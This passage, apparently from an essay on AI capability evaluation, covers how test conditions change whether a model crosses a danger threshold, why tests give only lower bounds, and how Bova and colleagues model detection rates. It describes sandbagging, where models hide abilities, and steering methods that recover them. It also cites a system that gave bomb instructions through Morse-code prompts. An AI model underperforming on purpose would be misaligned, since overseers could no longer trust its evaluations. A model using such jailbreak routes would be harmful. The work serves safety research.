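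That last wording also exposes a weakness in the comparison with solubility. A chemist can check with a thermometer that water has reached 25°C, but an evaluator who hires five specialists for a month gets only an estimate, because another five might find a better prompt. Solubility also depends on a few quantities that chemists know how to measure, while prompts can differ in more ways than anyone could list. Voudouris and colleagues compare AI evaluation today to early thermometry, when researchers still had to discover which physical quantities reliably tracked heat.

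If evaluators discover the corresponding quantities for AI, they could state a threshold as a level of difficulty instead of a percentage on a particular test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* already separates a system's level of capability from the demands of each question. A policy could then require safeguards for any model that succeeds at least half the time on tasks of a certain difficulty. Testers using different questions could still compare their results.

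### One model and a 50% threshold

An invented example shows how much depends on the conditions. A policy requires extra safeguards once a model "can do" at least half of the tasks in some dangerous field. The developer tests one model on 100 of these tasks in five ways:

| Conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22% |
| Prompt with solved examples | 38% |
| Solved examples and tools | 55% |
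| Solved examples, tools and hints from an expert | 71% |
| Answer included in the prompt | 100% |

The verdict depends on what "can do" means:

| Reading of "can do" | Figure that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at least 50% on the plain test | 22% | Below |
| Succeeds with a reasonable prompt and no tools | 38% | Below, so far |
| Succeeds with ordinary tools | 55% | Above |
| Succeeds under some conditions when it tries | 71% | Above |
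| Succeeds for an attacker with expert help | 71% | Above |
| Succeeds under any conditions whatever | 100% | Above |
| Gives people significant uplift | None of these | Unknown |

Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, which covers prompts but not tools, gives 38%, though a better prompt could raise that figure. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows tools as part of the background conditions. It rules out the 100% because copying explains that score, and it gives 71% if the model really attempted all the tasks and the hints didn't solve them for it. Only the reading on which any conditions count can be dismissed outright, because it would put every model that can copy above the threshold.

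Whether the hints solved part of the task for the model depends on what they contained. "Check each step before going on" would suit almost any task, but "the mistake is in step three" gives part of the answer away. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* offers a way to measure this using two success rates. A model's natural capability is its success rate without help, and its intrinsic capability is its success rate when given the correct results of the earlier steps. If the hints contained exactly those results, the model's natural capability with the same tools and examples would be 55% and its intrinsic capability would be 71%. These figures don't conflict, because each definition specifies the conditions.

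The same method also uses false hints. If these lowered the model's score from 55% to 15%, the model would be relying heavily on what the expert told it, and the 71% would partly measure the expert's ability. If the model still scored 50% with false hints, it would be catching most of the mistakes or working without the hints.

The first table can't show uplift. If the expert could complete 90% of the tasks alone, a score of 71% with the expert's help is no improvement for the expert. It may be a large improvement for a novice who gets the same hints from somebody else. To measure that, the developer would have to give the tasks to novices with and without the model.

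Test results also vary by chance. A model whose true success rate with tools was exactly 50% would complete 55 or more of 100 tasks about 18% of the time. Testing on 1,000 tasks would nearly settle whether the rate with tools is above 50%, but it would not settle whether tools should count, because that isn't a question about the model. Whoever writes the policy has to decide that, preferably before anyone sees the results.

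### When every reasonable choice gives the same verdict

Some thresholds don't require such precision. The model would be above a 20% threshold even with a plain prompt, and below an 80% threshold under every condition except the one that gave away the answer. With either threshold, testers who disagreed about tools and hints would still agree on the verdict. Similarly, people disagree about where to draw the line for a vague word like "bald", but a man with no hair is bald by any reasonable standard.

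This is a good reply for models that are far from a threshold, and it supports coarse thresholds with wide gaps between them. It helps less as models improve. Suppose the scores with examples, with tools and with hints all rise by three points a month. The score with hints reaches 50% first, and the score with examples, which is 33 points lower, gets there 11 months later. During those 11 months, whether the model has reached the threshold depends on which conditions count.

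A cautious developer could apply the safeguards as soon as any reasonable reading puts the model above the threshold. This policy is defensible and makes it less important to agree on exactly what the threshold refers to. However, it could mean up to 11 months of safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary, and someone still has to decide which readings are reasonable.

### Looking for the missing theory inside the model

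Research on how models work internally might eventually show which limits are external to an ability. If researchers could identify the mechanism that stores a piece of knowledge and the separate mechanism that keeps the model from using it, they would have something like Chomsky's division between grammar and memory. Evaluators would then no longer have to guess which test conditions to use.

The experiments with hidden abilities are a first step, but they have mostly identified what keeps a model from showing an ability, rather than the ability itself. Le and colleagues found that the direction they had to adjust depended on how a model had come to underperform, not on what it was withholding. An adjustment from school science therefore worked for hazardous knowledge too, but the direction contains little information about how much hazardous knowledge a model has. The direction also differed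 depending on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so testers would need to know or guess the cause.

The method also needs an example of honest behaviour for comparison. An evaluator who knew the password could easily produce one, but would not need the method. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, the researchers instead supply the opening words of the model's reply, which recovers part of the hidden ability, and compare the model's internal activity with and without those words. This comparison would be impossible if nothing brought out even part of the ability.

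Voudouris and colleagues think that evaluators can measure a disposition without knowing the mechanism behind it, as engineers can measure the force that breaks a glass without explaining why it breaks. That seems right for a threshold with stated conditions. Knowledge of mechanisms would be more useful for a threshold that refers to competence in general, because it could show which conditions add competence and which only remove an obstacle to showing it. It would not show which abilities matter for harm. Even with a complete map of a model's planning machinery, policy writers would still have to decide whether a long cyberattack requires planning.

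### Why tests give only a lower bound

Even when a policy has fixed the conditions, failure is weaker evidence than success, because another permitted prompt may work better. The best result so far is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, as long as it wasn't due to luck, memorisation or a leaked answer. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a capability. They mention a system that consistently gave instructions for making bombs when people asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released.

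Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this situation mathematically. They place every danger on a single scale, *y*, and give the system a true but hidden level, *y*ₜ. Tests for dangers above that level detect nothing, and tests for lower levels may or may not detect the danger. The estimate is the highest level at which a test detects danger, so it can fall below the true level but never exceed it.

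The chance of missing a danger depends on a sensitivity, *r*(*y*), which is high where testers have many good tests and low where they have few. If a system has passed a threshold *y*\*, the probability that the tests fail to reveal it is

P(miss) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with *u* running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

The integral adds up the sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. If the sensitivity is constant, the formula becomes exp(−*r*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)). With a threshold at 5 and a system at 10, it gives these results:

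| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% |

Good tests just above the threshold make up for much of the weakness of tests at higher levels. If the threshold itself lies where tests are weak, a crossing is much more likely to be missed. With a threshold at 8 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the chance of missing it is 82%. Systems that have only just passed a threshold are also easy to miss. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a system at 5.5 would go undetected 78% of the time.

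Once the system is well above zero, the estimate falls short by about 1/*r* on average, which is half a point on the scale when the sensitivity *r* is 2 and two points when it is 0.5. A developer who knew the sensitivity could correct for this, but Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity will usually be hard to measure. They also assume that tests never raise a false alarm, though they concede that real tests may.

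The statistical model assumes a hidden level of competence, so it can't be used to argue that latent competence is fixed. In the example with the 50% threshold, the AI model would have one level with tools and another without them, and an evaluator has to choose between them before the formula means anything. The statistical model also reduces knowledge, persistence and help to the user to a single number, which is convenient but leaves out cases where an AI model is strong in one and weak in another.

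A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound, which Bova and colleagues leave to future work. One approach is to give testers better conditions than any attacker is likely to have, including a version of the model without refusals. If the model still does badly, that is good evidence that an attacker would do badly too.

Testers' failure to get a model over a threshold doesn't prove that it can't get there, because a released model has many more users than testers. If each independent team has a 5% chance of finding a prompt that takes the model over the threshold, one team of testers will probably find nothing, but at least one of 100 outside teams will almost certainly succeed. A developer can therefore defend "five specialists with these tools searched for a month and never got above 38%" much more easily than "the model can't do it". Outsiders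 can also use the first statement to decide what to try next.
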